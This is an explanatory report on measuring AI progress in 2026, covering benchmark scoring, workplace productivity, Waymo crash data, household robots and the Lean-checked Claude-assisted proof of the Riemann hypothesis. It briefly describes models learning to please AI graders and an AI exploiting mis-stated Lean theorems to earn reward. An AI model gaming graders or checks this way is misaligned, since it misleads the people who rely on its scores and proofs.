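METR released a new version of its chart on 20 November 2026, with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks models can complete has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. In the original 2025 paper, the best models succeeded half the time on tasks that take people around 110 minutes, and this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

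The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also included work that no program can grade. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models may do poorly partly because reinforcement learning is harder to apply to such work.

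The trend in METR's data is more certain than the horizon of any one model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. METR uses only successful human attempts to set a task's length, so a task that most people fail can look shorter than it should. Taking failures into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, turning a 10-hour horizon into about 4 or 23 hours.

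Equal steps on the chart may not represent equal progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

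These horizons also apply mainly to software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other fields, including the use of ordinary computer programs. The trends were similar but the horizons differed, and METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all paid work.

### Freelance projects and office work

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 projects that clients paid freelancers to do. The projects are worth $144,000 in total and come from fields such as architecture, video animation, audio and data analysis. An agent gets the client's brief and must deliver the finished work, which people then compare with the freelancer's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines the automation rate as the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

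At launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, completed only 2.5% of the projects, or six. By July 2026 the best rate had risen to 16.1%, or about 39 projects (Clark 2026, *Import AI 464*). That figure predates the release of GPT-6 Astra. The share of the money that agents could have earned may be quite different. Scale AI, which developed the test with the Center for AI Safety, puts the median project value at $200 and the average at $600, so a small number of expensive projects account for much of the total. If agents mostly completed the cheaper projects, they would earn much less than 16% of the money.

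AI systems do much better on OpenAI's GDPval, which covers 44 occupations. Experienced professionals compare a document, spreadsheet or other file made by an AI with one made by a person in the same occupation, without knowing which is which. When OpenAI introduced the test in September 2025, graders rated GPT-5's work at least as good as the person's in about 39% of comparisons. The same model completed 1.7% of the projects on the Remote Labor Index, according to UNU's *Beyond the Hype*. In December 2025, OpenAI reported a GDPval score of about 71% for GPT-5.2.

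The scoring rules are fairly similar, so most of the difference probably comes from the work itself. GDPval consists largely of office tasks that a model can complete by writing text or code. Many of the freelance projects require an agent to operate design software and spot faults by looking at a three-dimensional model or listening to a recording. The projects are also long, taking a professional a median of about 11.5 hours. A mostly complete report can still be useful, but a client will probably reject an animation in which one object passes through another.

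Neither score shows how much of a job AI can do. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, expect AI to become more useful in practice as scores on such tests rise, but point out that the tasks are well-defined and relatively self-contained. An accountant also has to find out what a client needs, obtain missing records and deal with the consequences of last year's mistakes. An AI could score high on GDPval without being able to do any of this.

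Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, collected more than 60,000 judgments from experienced workers on over 6,000 job tasks. They found that AI had mostly improved gradually across many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few. But they chose tasks that a language model could attempt in text, so their result applies more to the kind of work in GDPval than to animation or architecture.

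Human judges are expensive, and companies increasingly use AI to grade such work. This creates a new problem if models learn what an AI grader scores highly. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at learning this but often misunderstands what the user wants. His view partly summarizes users' reactions, so it is weak evidence of how often these misunderstandings happen.

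### Full marks and partial credit

OSWorld 2.0 tests whether agents can complete long office procedures using desktop programs and websites. Its 108 procedures take people a median of about 1.6 hours, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026). *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports that agents need more than 250 steps on average, compared with fewer than 30 in the first version.

Published results include scores of 20.6% and 72.6%. The first counts only tasks that the agent completed in full, while the second gives partial credit. *RSIAgent* (2026) sets out the two formulas. If sᵢ is the score on task i, from 0 to 1, and there are N tasks:

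- partial score = 100 × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N
- binary score = 100 × (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) / N

Suppose an agent has to enter figures from five invoices in a spreadsheet and email it to a manager. If it misreads one invoice, it might earn 0.8 towards the partial score but nothing towards the binary one. A single system could produce both published figures, a binary score of 20.6% and a partial score of 72.6%, if it completed 20.6% of the tasks in full and averaged 65.5% on the others.

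Comparing one system's 20.6% with another's 72.6% is therefore almost no help in judging which is better. The partial score is a reasonable guide when a person will finish the work anyway and can easily see what is missing. The binary score is better when nobody will check the work, since a spreadsheet with one wrong figure may be worse than none. Even two binary scores can come from different sets of tasks. *RSIAgent*, for instance, reports results on an 82-task subset that works offline.

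### Research on unpublished questions

Tests of AI systems' ability to do research usually set narrow problems with checkable answers or send AI-written papers to anonymous reviewers, who may be overworked and inconsistent. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, instead gave agents the main question of a good paper that its authors had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The paper hadn't been published yet, so the agents couldn't look up the answer. Those authors, who knew the subject well, graded the result.

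The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing for each of two papers. They did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions. The original authors rejected both results. The main agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.6 Sol did similarly on one of the papers.

This is a good test of whether an agent can decide what to try and recognise a result that matters, because it got no automatic signal when it succeeded. But two papers are too few to show how often agents would fail, and authors who have spent months on one approach may undervalue another. The result does agree with METR's finding that models are worse at designing useful tests than at writing software.

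### From benchmarks to workplaces

Studies of people using AI at work include conditions that benchmarks leave out, such as unclear requests, unfamiliar codebases, colleagues and deadlines. But those people also choose which tasks to give the AI and step in when it goes wrong, so better results may not mean that the model has improved.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* measures how often coding agents complete its researchers' real tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied a lot by type of work, with agents completing 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models.

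OpenAI warned that staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) ("OpenAI's AI agents already complete 46% of short research tasks on their own"). Such a change could greatly affect the success rate even if the agents did not improve. For example, if agents succeed at 80% of routine tasks and 20% of difficult ones, increasing the share of routine tasks from 10% to 50% would raise the overall success rate from 26% to 50%. The success rate could also understate improvement, because staff who trust a model more may give it harder work.

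Naam uses these data to argue that METR's chart greatly exaggerates what agents can do in practice. He calculates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and one of 9 minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google.

Naam is right that success on a benchmark overstates success at work, but part of the gap comes from measuring task length by different people's time. METR's task lengths are for people new to a project, and Naam mentions an estimate that experts may be up to ten times faster. A task that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes could take METR's contractors 160 minutes. If the full factor of ten applied, the remaining gap would be three- or fourfold. METR has found that agents do worse on messy tasks and when people judge the whole result instead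 of relying on automatic tests, which could explain much of the rest.

People still supply most of the ideas. When OpenAI asked staff about GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, those who worked on post-training and safety said people came up with all the main ideas, though models helped to carry them out. Some pre-training researchers said they had developed parts of their work jointly with Codex. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers also told METR that they make progress mainly with AI's help, and that little of the work is fully autonomous. Any gain in such a workplace therefore comes from people and AI together.

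People's own estimates of that gain are unreliable. In informal polls at Anthropic, staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR dismissed this as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up one person's work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounted for around 80% of the acceleration. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. Outsiders can't easily settle the question, because Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

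Speeding up one step also moves the delay to the next. One developer in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) drafted a 90-page document in 20 minutes but needed two days to complete and review it. That was still much faster than the usual two weeks, but the improvement was much smaller than the drafting time alone suggests. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026), a study of 802 developers at a company that wanted to double its output with AI, takes its title from the same problem. Such a target can also distort the data, since developers can raise a count of code changes by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

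The amount of software that reaches users is harder to inflate than coding activity. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise correspondingly. A bottleneck in review could produce this gap. If a team that wrote and released 10 changes a week now writes 28 but can review only 13, its releases rise by just 30%. The extra code may also be less valuable, or go into experiments that developers never meant to release. Downloads also depend on demand, so they can stay flat even when the software improves.

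Slow adoption can hide an AI's abilities too. A company may have to change who reviews work and who is responsible for mistakes before agents make much difference to what it sells. Use varies widely even at OpenAI, where the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices in October, while those at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. Results from such a company may show what agents can do for experts who know the agents' weaknesses and have almost unlimited access, but few other employers could afford to use them in the same way.

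## Driving and robotics

On 22 November 2026, Elon Musk wrote on X that "undeniable superintelligence has arrived". According to El Cronista (2026), he was responding to a post about the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that an Anthropic researcher said he had solved with Claude. Yann LeCun replied that there is still no "level-5 autonomous driving", though most 17-year-olds can learn to drive in 20 hours, and no robot that comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training. NDTV (2026) quotes one user who objected that the 17-year-old "had 17 years of training" and another who wrote that superhuman self-driving cars already carry customers.

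LeCun has made this argument since at least 2024, when he said an AI smarter than people could learn to drive in under a day, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI boss slams Elon Musk*. Both men have money at stake. Musk's companies sell AI models and robotaxi rides, while LeCun's start-up AMI Labs has raised $1.03 billion to develop an alternative to language models, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026).

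The exchange mixes three questions: how well a trained system performs, how much experience it needed, and what range of conditions it works in. Robotaxis are evidence about performance, the teenager's 17 years are relevant to experience, and Level 5 is mainly about the range of conditions.

### The levels of driving automation

SAE International, an engineering organisation that sets vehicle standards, defines six levels by how the system and a person divide the driving.

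| Level | What the system does | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief help, such as emergency braking | Drive |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Do the rest |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road constantly |
| 3 | Does all the driving in certain conditions | Take over when asked |
| 4 | Does all the driving in certain conditions, and stops safely if it can't continue | Nothing in those conditions |
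| 5 | Does all the driving wherever a competent person could | Nothing |

Waymo's robotaxis are at level 4. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" feature requires constant supervision despite its name, which puts it at level 2.

A higher level doesn't mean better driving. A car that can drive itself only in one quiet suburb, and often crashes there, could still be at level 4. LeCun is right that level 5 doesn't exist yet, but robotaxis could drive better than people in the places where they operate. His comparison also unfairly holds cars to a higher standard than teenagers. A teenager with 20 hours of practice can't drive as well as a competent adult in every condition either, and many would struggle on an icy freeway at night.

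### Waymo's crash record

The main peer-reviewed evidence comes from Waymo's own researchers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver, up to January 2025. It compares the crashes that Waymo must report to the US road-safety regulator with police records of human drivers' crashes in the same areas and on the same types of road. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists or a single vehicle were also significantly rarer, and none of the 11 crash types was significantly more common.

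Waymo has since applied these methods to 271.3 million miles driven in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area up to June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. The table compares the number of injury crashes Waymo had with the number expected for human drivers over the same distance, regardless of fault.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
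|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Front-to-rear crashes show the smallest reduction of these types, probably because they include cases where another driver hits a Waymo car from behind.

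Waymo raises the human crash rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. This makes its cars look only slightly better, since the reduction would still be about 74% without the correction.

Empty cars are another possible problem, because they contain nobody who could be injured. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without a passenger, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). But crashes in which an airbag goes off in any vehicle also fell by 82%, and Waymo says its airbags work whether or not anyone is in the car.

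The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers and people in old cars. The age of the cars explains little of the difference. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re found that Waymo had 86% fewer insurance claims for property damage and 90% fewer for injuries than people driving newer cars. There is no similar comparison with sober, attentive drivers on real roads, so the data show that Waymo is safer than average drivers, but not how much safer it is than careful ones. Waymo also hasn't driven far enough for a reliable comparison of fatal crashes.

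These results don't apply to driverless cars in general. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared Waymo's and Cruise's early driverless services in San Francisco with human ride-hail drivers. Waymo had a lower crash rate than the human drivers, but Cruise had a significantly higher one.

### Freeways, snow and remote staff

Waymo's comparison excludes freeways, where its cars have driven far fewer miles. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a freeway construction zone in California. The next day, one tried to get past police vehicles that were slowing traffic. Less than two weeks before Musk's post, California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo suspended freeway rides everywhere (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo said the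 construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries, but the California regulator considered the repeated incidents an imminent hazard. Similar incidents had happened in May.

The data also include hardly any snow. Waymo opened its service to the public in Denver in September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*), so it will soon have more experience of winter driving. The service already provides more than 500,000 paid rides a week in 15 markets, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*.

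Waymo's cars also get help from remote workers. In an unclear situation, a car can request advice, which it may accept or reject. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that about 70 such workers were on duty at any time in February 2026, for 3,000 cars giving over 400,000 rides a week. Even if all 70 worked without a break, they could spend less than two minutes on each ride on average, so they can't be driving the cars, though they could be helping briefly on every ride.

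How often remote staff help the cars is unknown. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from US Senator Edward J. Markey's office, states that all seven companies he asked refused to disclose this. It also describes a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus after a remote worker gave it incorrect information. The crash data measure the cars and the remote staff together, so they can't show how safely the cars would drive without help.

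### Robots in unfamiliar homes

The closest thing to a general-purpose robot is one controlled by a vision-language-action model. Developers start with a model trained on images and text from the web, then train it on recordings of robots doing tasks until it can turn camera images and an instruction into movements. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) tested such a model, made by the company Physical Intelligence, in homes that were not in its training data.

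Told to clean a kitchen, the model first writes a smaller task, such as "pick up the plate", and then produces the movements for it. In symbols:

P(movements, subtask | view, task) = P(subtask | view, task) × P(movements | view, subtask)

Here the view consists of the camera images and the positions of the robot's joints. The overall task affects the movements only through the choice of subtask, so the model can learn to pick up a plate from recordings of a robot that has never cleaned a kitchen. This matters because recordings of household robots are scarce. The training data included about 400 hours of mobile robots doing chores in about 100 homes, but these made up only 2.4% of the examples in the first stage of training. Most of the rest came from other robots and the web.

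The researchers tested the robots in three real homes on putting dishes in a sink, items in a drawer and laundry in a basket. They ran ten trials of each task in each home and reported that the robots succeeded consistently. The score was roughly the share of steps completed, so a robot that always left half the dishes on the counter would still get about 50%.

The researchers also varied the number of places in the training data from 3 to 104 and tested the resulting models in mock homes. Performance generally improved with more places, and the model trained on 104 did about as well as one trained on data from the test homes. For these chores, the model had largely overcome the problem of unfamiliar homes. But the chores were similar to those in its training, so the experiment doesn't show that it could learn a new kind of chore.

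The same model can also fail at tasks it was trained on. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) reports success rates of 100% for pushing buttons, 28% for putting groceries in a cupboard and 0% for putting shapes in a shape sorter, apparently in simulation. The model also scored 0% at fitting an object onto a peg, so the difficulty may be precise alignment.

Other tests on real robots in 2026 give mixed results:

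- *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) tested a model called VLAct with ten runs per task. It succeeded in 92.5% of runs on familiar short tasks and scored 82.5% on long tasks under unfamiliar conditions. A comparison model without the same robot pre-training got 77.5% and 47.5%.
- *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) tested seven models in more than 800 runs. One of them, an older design called ACT that isn't built on a language model, succeeded in 18% of runs under familiar conditions and 8% under unfamiliar ones. That is only about 9 successes in 50 runs and 3 in 40, so the difference could be chance.

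VLAct's 82.5% score includes partial credit for finished steps, while its 92.5% score does not. If a task had three steps and the robot had an independent 82.5% chance of completing each, it would finish the whole task 56% of the time. Success rates can also leave out clumsy or risky behaviour. In simulated homes and similar settings, *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) found many mistakes that the usual scores don't measure.

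None of these tests included children, so they don't directly test LeCun's claim about eight-year-olds. The claim is still very plausible, since shape sorters are toys for toddlers. A fair comparison would have to account for the robot's body, because many tasks are harder with a simple two-fingered gripper than with a hand.

### Twenty hours or seventeen years?

LeCun's own calculations support the reply that a teenager has 17 years of experience. He estimates that a child is awake for about 16,000 hours in its first four years and receives about 2 megabytes of visual data a second. The total is about 100 terabytes, roughly the amount of text used to train the largest language models, according to CafeF's *Lấy ví dụ về một đứa trẻ 4 tuổi* ("Taking the example of a four-year-old"). LeCun uses this comparison to argue that text alone is not enough to reach human-level intelligence. But his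 estimate also means that a new driver has already spent years learning how objects move and what people are likely to do.

A 17-year-old has been awake for about 87,000 hours, assuming 15 waking hours a day after the age of four. LeCun says that Musk has "billions of hours" of driving data. One billion hours is 50 million times the 20 hours of driving practice but only about 11,000 times the 87,000 waking hours, so counting childhood makes the gap much smaller but doesn't close it.

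This comparison is very rough. LeCun gave no source for the billions of hours, and a company may train on only a small part of the recordings it owns. Hours of experience also differ in value, since most driving is uneventful and most of childhood has nothing to do with cars. People may start with useful evolved abilities, which are hard to express in hours.

The example of robotaxis doesn't answer LeCun's point about experience. Waymo says its system has hundreds of human lifetimes of driving experience, including simulation. Its safety record shows what a system can achieve with that much practice, but not that it learns as quickly as a person.

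Slow learning may not matter much to a robotaxi company, which can train one system and copy it to thousands of cars, whereas every teenager has to learn to drive separately. It is a bigger problem for household robots, which have far fewer recordings to learn from and many more kinds of task to learn. If each new chore required hundreds of hours of demonstrations, a robot could become excellent at common chores and still be unable to help with an unusual one.

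### Which definitions of AGI require physical skill?

Most of the definitions of AGI don't require physical ability. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude it. The frameworks of Morris and colleagues and of Burnell and colleagues are about cognition, so a system could probably qualify under either without being able to control a robot. OpenAI's charter doesn't specify whether physical work counts. If it does, a system that could do only office work might fall short.

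ARC Prize's definition best fits LeCun's argument, because it requires a system to learn any human skill as efficiently as people do. Taken literally, that includes driving and housework, so a system that needed millions of hours to learn to drive would not qualify, no matter how rarely it crashed.

This argument also draws on different systems, since Claude worked on the proof and Waymo's cars use software developed for driving. These systems show that AI can do both things, but not that any one system can. A direct test would give a general model like Claude about 20 hours in a driving simulator unlike anything in its training and compare it with teenagers who had the same practice. The model wouldn't need a body, so the test would separate its ability to learn from the limits of today's robots.

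## Mathematical and scientific discoveries credited to AI

The proof that Musk and LeCun were arguing about is the best known of several discoveries that people credited to AI in 2026. Each is a single case, so it shows what is possible but not how often AI succeeds. To judge such a discovery, a reader needs to know:

- who checked the result, and how
- how many attempts failed
- what people supplied
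- which model did the work, and whether others can use it
- how much was already known

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied the zeta function, which for numbers greater than 1 is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Riemann extended the zeta function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The Riemann hypothesis is that all its other zeros have a real part of 1/2.

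The zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. For example, a formula by Carl Friedrich Gauss predicts about 78,627 primes below one million, but there are 78,498 (Datta, 2026, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*). If the hypothesis is true, the formula's error at any large number x is less than √x · ln(x) / 8π, which is about 550 at one million. Many other theorems depend on the hypothesis or on a broader version of it.

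On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a four-page note on his website saying that he had found a proof with Claude. Instead of a paper, he released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an independent guide to the code, describes an argument with three main parts:

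1. A certain sum over the primes up to x, adjusted for its expected size, stays below roughly √x over long stretches.
2. A zero with a real part above 1/2 would push the sum over that limit, so there is no such zero.
3. The zeros come in pairs that mirror each other around 1/2. Since there are none on one side, there are none on the other, apart from the known ones at −2, −4 and so on.

The first part is the hard one, and Alpöge based it on a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's method limits the number of points of a certain kind by finding a polynomial that is zero at all of them. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, but if each one counts ten times, as 3 does in (x − 3)¹⁰, there can be at most ten different points. Showing that a zero counts more than once involves taking derivatives, and there is no obvious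 way to differentiate a whole number.

Alpöge says that he found a substitute, a chain of transformations called theta lifts, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be: about √x steps for primes up to x, or 1,000 steps for primes up to one million. By his account, he chose the approach and guided the work to the right setting, and Claude then made many of the technical advances. He wrote that near the end Claude "far outpaced me". Hindustan Times reports that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out and that he warned his description of them "might make zero sense".

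This account is the main evidence of who did what, and it comes from an Anthropic employee who relied partly on summaries written by Claude. He published the proof a day after Anthropic's shares began trading. He called the timing "horrible" and denied the cynical explanation. Even if his account is accurate, it describes what Claude achieved with a specialist who had hoped to solve this problem since he was a student. Someone without specialist training might not have known which approach to suggest.

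Alpöge wrote in the announcement that a version in ordinary language had reached more than 250,000 pages, and many news reports gave this as the length of the proof. He later apologised for the figure, calling it a joke, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

### What a Lean check establishes

A Lean file contains the statement of a theorem and instructions for proving it. A large part of the software translates the instructions into elementary steps, and a much smaller program, the kernel, checks that each step follows from the rules of logic. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* ("If the question is how we can know that a mathematical solution is correct") compares the kernel to an auditor, who doesn't need to understand a company's business to see whether its accounts balance. The kernel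 checks a proof the same way whether a person or an AI wrote it.

But Lean's kernel checks only the theorem in the file, which may not be the theorem people have in mind. Suppose someone meant to prove something about every number where the zeta function is 0, but wrote "every number where it is both 0 and 1" by mistake. There are no such numbers, so Lean would accept a very short proof of almost any claim about them. An AI rewarded whenever Lean accepts its proof could learn to exploit such mistakes.

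Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London set out four tests for such claims in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities, the people who develop and use Lean and its shared library of mathematics, applied the tests in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). It certifies that both the statement of the hypothesis and the proof are correct. News reports often attribute the document to the Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative, but those two organisations only endorsed it.

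| Test | What could go wrong | How the communities checked |
|---|---|---|
| Is the statement the right one? | The file could state an easier theorem | They used Mathlib's existing statement, which experts had vetted |
| Does the code compile? | Parts could be broken or missing | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| Does the code prove that statement? | It could prove something slightly different | Two independent tools matched the theorem to Mathlib's |
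| Is the proof valid? | It could exploit a bug in Lean | Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it |

The first test was unusually easy to pass, because other people had written the statement before the proof existed. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe the project that produced it. In ordinary notation, it says that for every complex number s:

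if ζ(s) = 0, s is not −2, −4, −6, …, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2

(The zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean needs a value everywhere, so the statement excludes that point.)

The fourth test matters because Lean has had bugs, including one in 2026 that could have let it accept a false proof. A bug in one checker is unlikely to appear in another written by different people in a different language. Two of the checkers also come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false result, assuming standard set theory is sound.

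Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published a detailed record of the checks, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He reports that all 175,187 files compiled without errors and that the main theorems assume only Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker took 28 minutes to go through the whole proof. Sutherland used Claude Code to help run the checks, but the checkers determine whether the proof passes, and other people got the same result without relying on his computer.

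The proof is therefore almost certainly correct, although hardly anyone could have read it when the communities certified it. The evidence for it is much better than for most claims about AI. The proof covers the Riemann hypothesis and the corresponding claim for Dirichlet L-functions, but not every proposed generalisation.

A formal check doesn't show why a theorem is true or whether the ideas in its proof are useful elsewhere. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard was "super excited" that someone had solved the problem, but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI. He also noted that no human yet fully understands it. The mathematician Eugenia Cheng, quoted in The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, compared the AI's proof to reaching the top of Everest by helicopter, an achievement in helicopter technology but not in mountaineering.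 This is a reasonable objection if the aim of mathematics is understanding, but a weaker objection to the AI's ability, since the AI still produced the proof.

People may come to understand the proof later. Datta reports that one team has compressed it to about 76,000 lines, less than 1% of its original length. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has released a draft explanation of its methods, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) ("Lean community certifies proof of the Riemann hypothesis").

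The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. This doesn't mean that it doubts the proof, because its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Martin Bridson, its president, called the announcement one "of historic significance". He told the BBC that the institute had not decided whether to award the prize, because its rules date from "a pre-AI era".

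### Failed attempts and earlier work

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that an attempt by Claude to solve the Riemann hypothesis had failed but had produced a new result about the share of zeros known to have a real part of 1/2. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* described the result as significant progress on a related problem. In the first of two sessions, Claude reportedly went through 650 ideas, none of which worked.

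A reader who knew only about November would count one success in one attempt. Anthropic published the earlier failure because something useful came out of it, and companies have less reason to publish failures that lead nowhere. Comparing the two attempts also can't show how much Alpöge's guidance contributed, because the model may have changed between them. His note didn't name the version of Claude, as International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* points out, and later reports describe it as unreleased. Outsiders can check the proof, but not whether the same model would find it again or could find it without an expert.

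Some of the groundwork was also recent. On 6 October, OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that keeps the zeros a fixed distance away from 1 without forcing them onto 1/2. Alpöge's timeline of his work begins that day, and he wrote that he recognised a version of Stepanov's method in one of OpenAI's arguments. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating found that OpenAI's proof used many familiar ideas that nobody had had the courage or foresight to combine. He says in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that the full proof looks very different at first glance. If he is right, this is evidence against the view that AI can only recombine what people have already tried, but a first glance at 17 million lines of code isn't enough to be sure.

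Alessandro Masullo, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, released a rival 900-page draft within hours of Alpöge's note. Business Today reports that he had worked on it for 12 years without AI. He warned that it could contain errors, and mathematicians are still reading it. If the draft is correct, AI was not necessary for solving the problem, though Alpöge and Claude were much faster, taking about six weeks.

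### Navier–Stokes and the dispute over credit

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. Another of the Clay Institute's prize problems is to determine whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or can break down in finite time. One accepted way to solve it is to construct an example of such a breakdown in a fluid pushed by a smooth outside force.

In September 2026, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted papers that constructed such breakdowns for related equations. They had used Claude and OpenAI's models. The same day, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved a forced version of the Navier–Stokes problem itself. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) puts the cost at millions of dollars in computing power.

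*Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize* (UA.News), citing the BBC, reported that people had not yet verified OpenAI's solution as confidently as the Riemann proof. But Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, had already listed a breakdown of the forced Navier–Stokes equations among theorems with a formal proof. Both reports can be true because a computer can check a proof long before specialists have studied it. On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result of their own, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

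The larger dispute is about credit. Buckmaster attributes the basic strategy to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had spent years constructing breakdowns with rougher forces. He alleged that Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked at Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory".

Buckmaster also says that OpenAI first told him its model had very little human input, but that he then learned a whole team had worked on the problem and had started the model on easier problems. He says the work began after news of his own project had reached OpenAI. He had not seen OpenAI's proof and said he didn't know whether it had used his data. If his account is right, people at OpenAI may have chosen a promising version of the problem, which can be a large part of solving it. A Lean check can't settle any of this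 because it checks only the finished proof.

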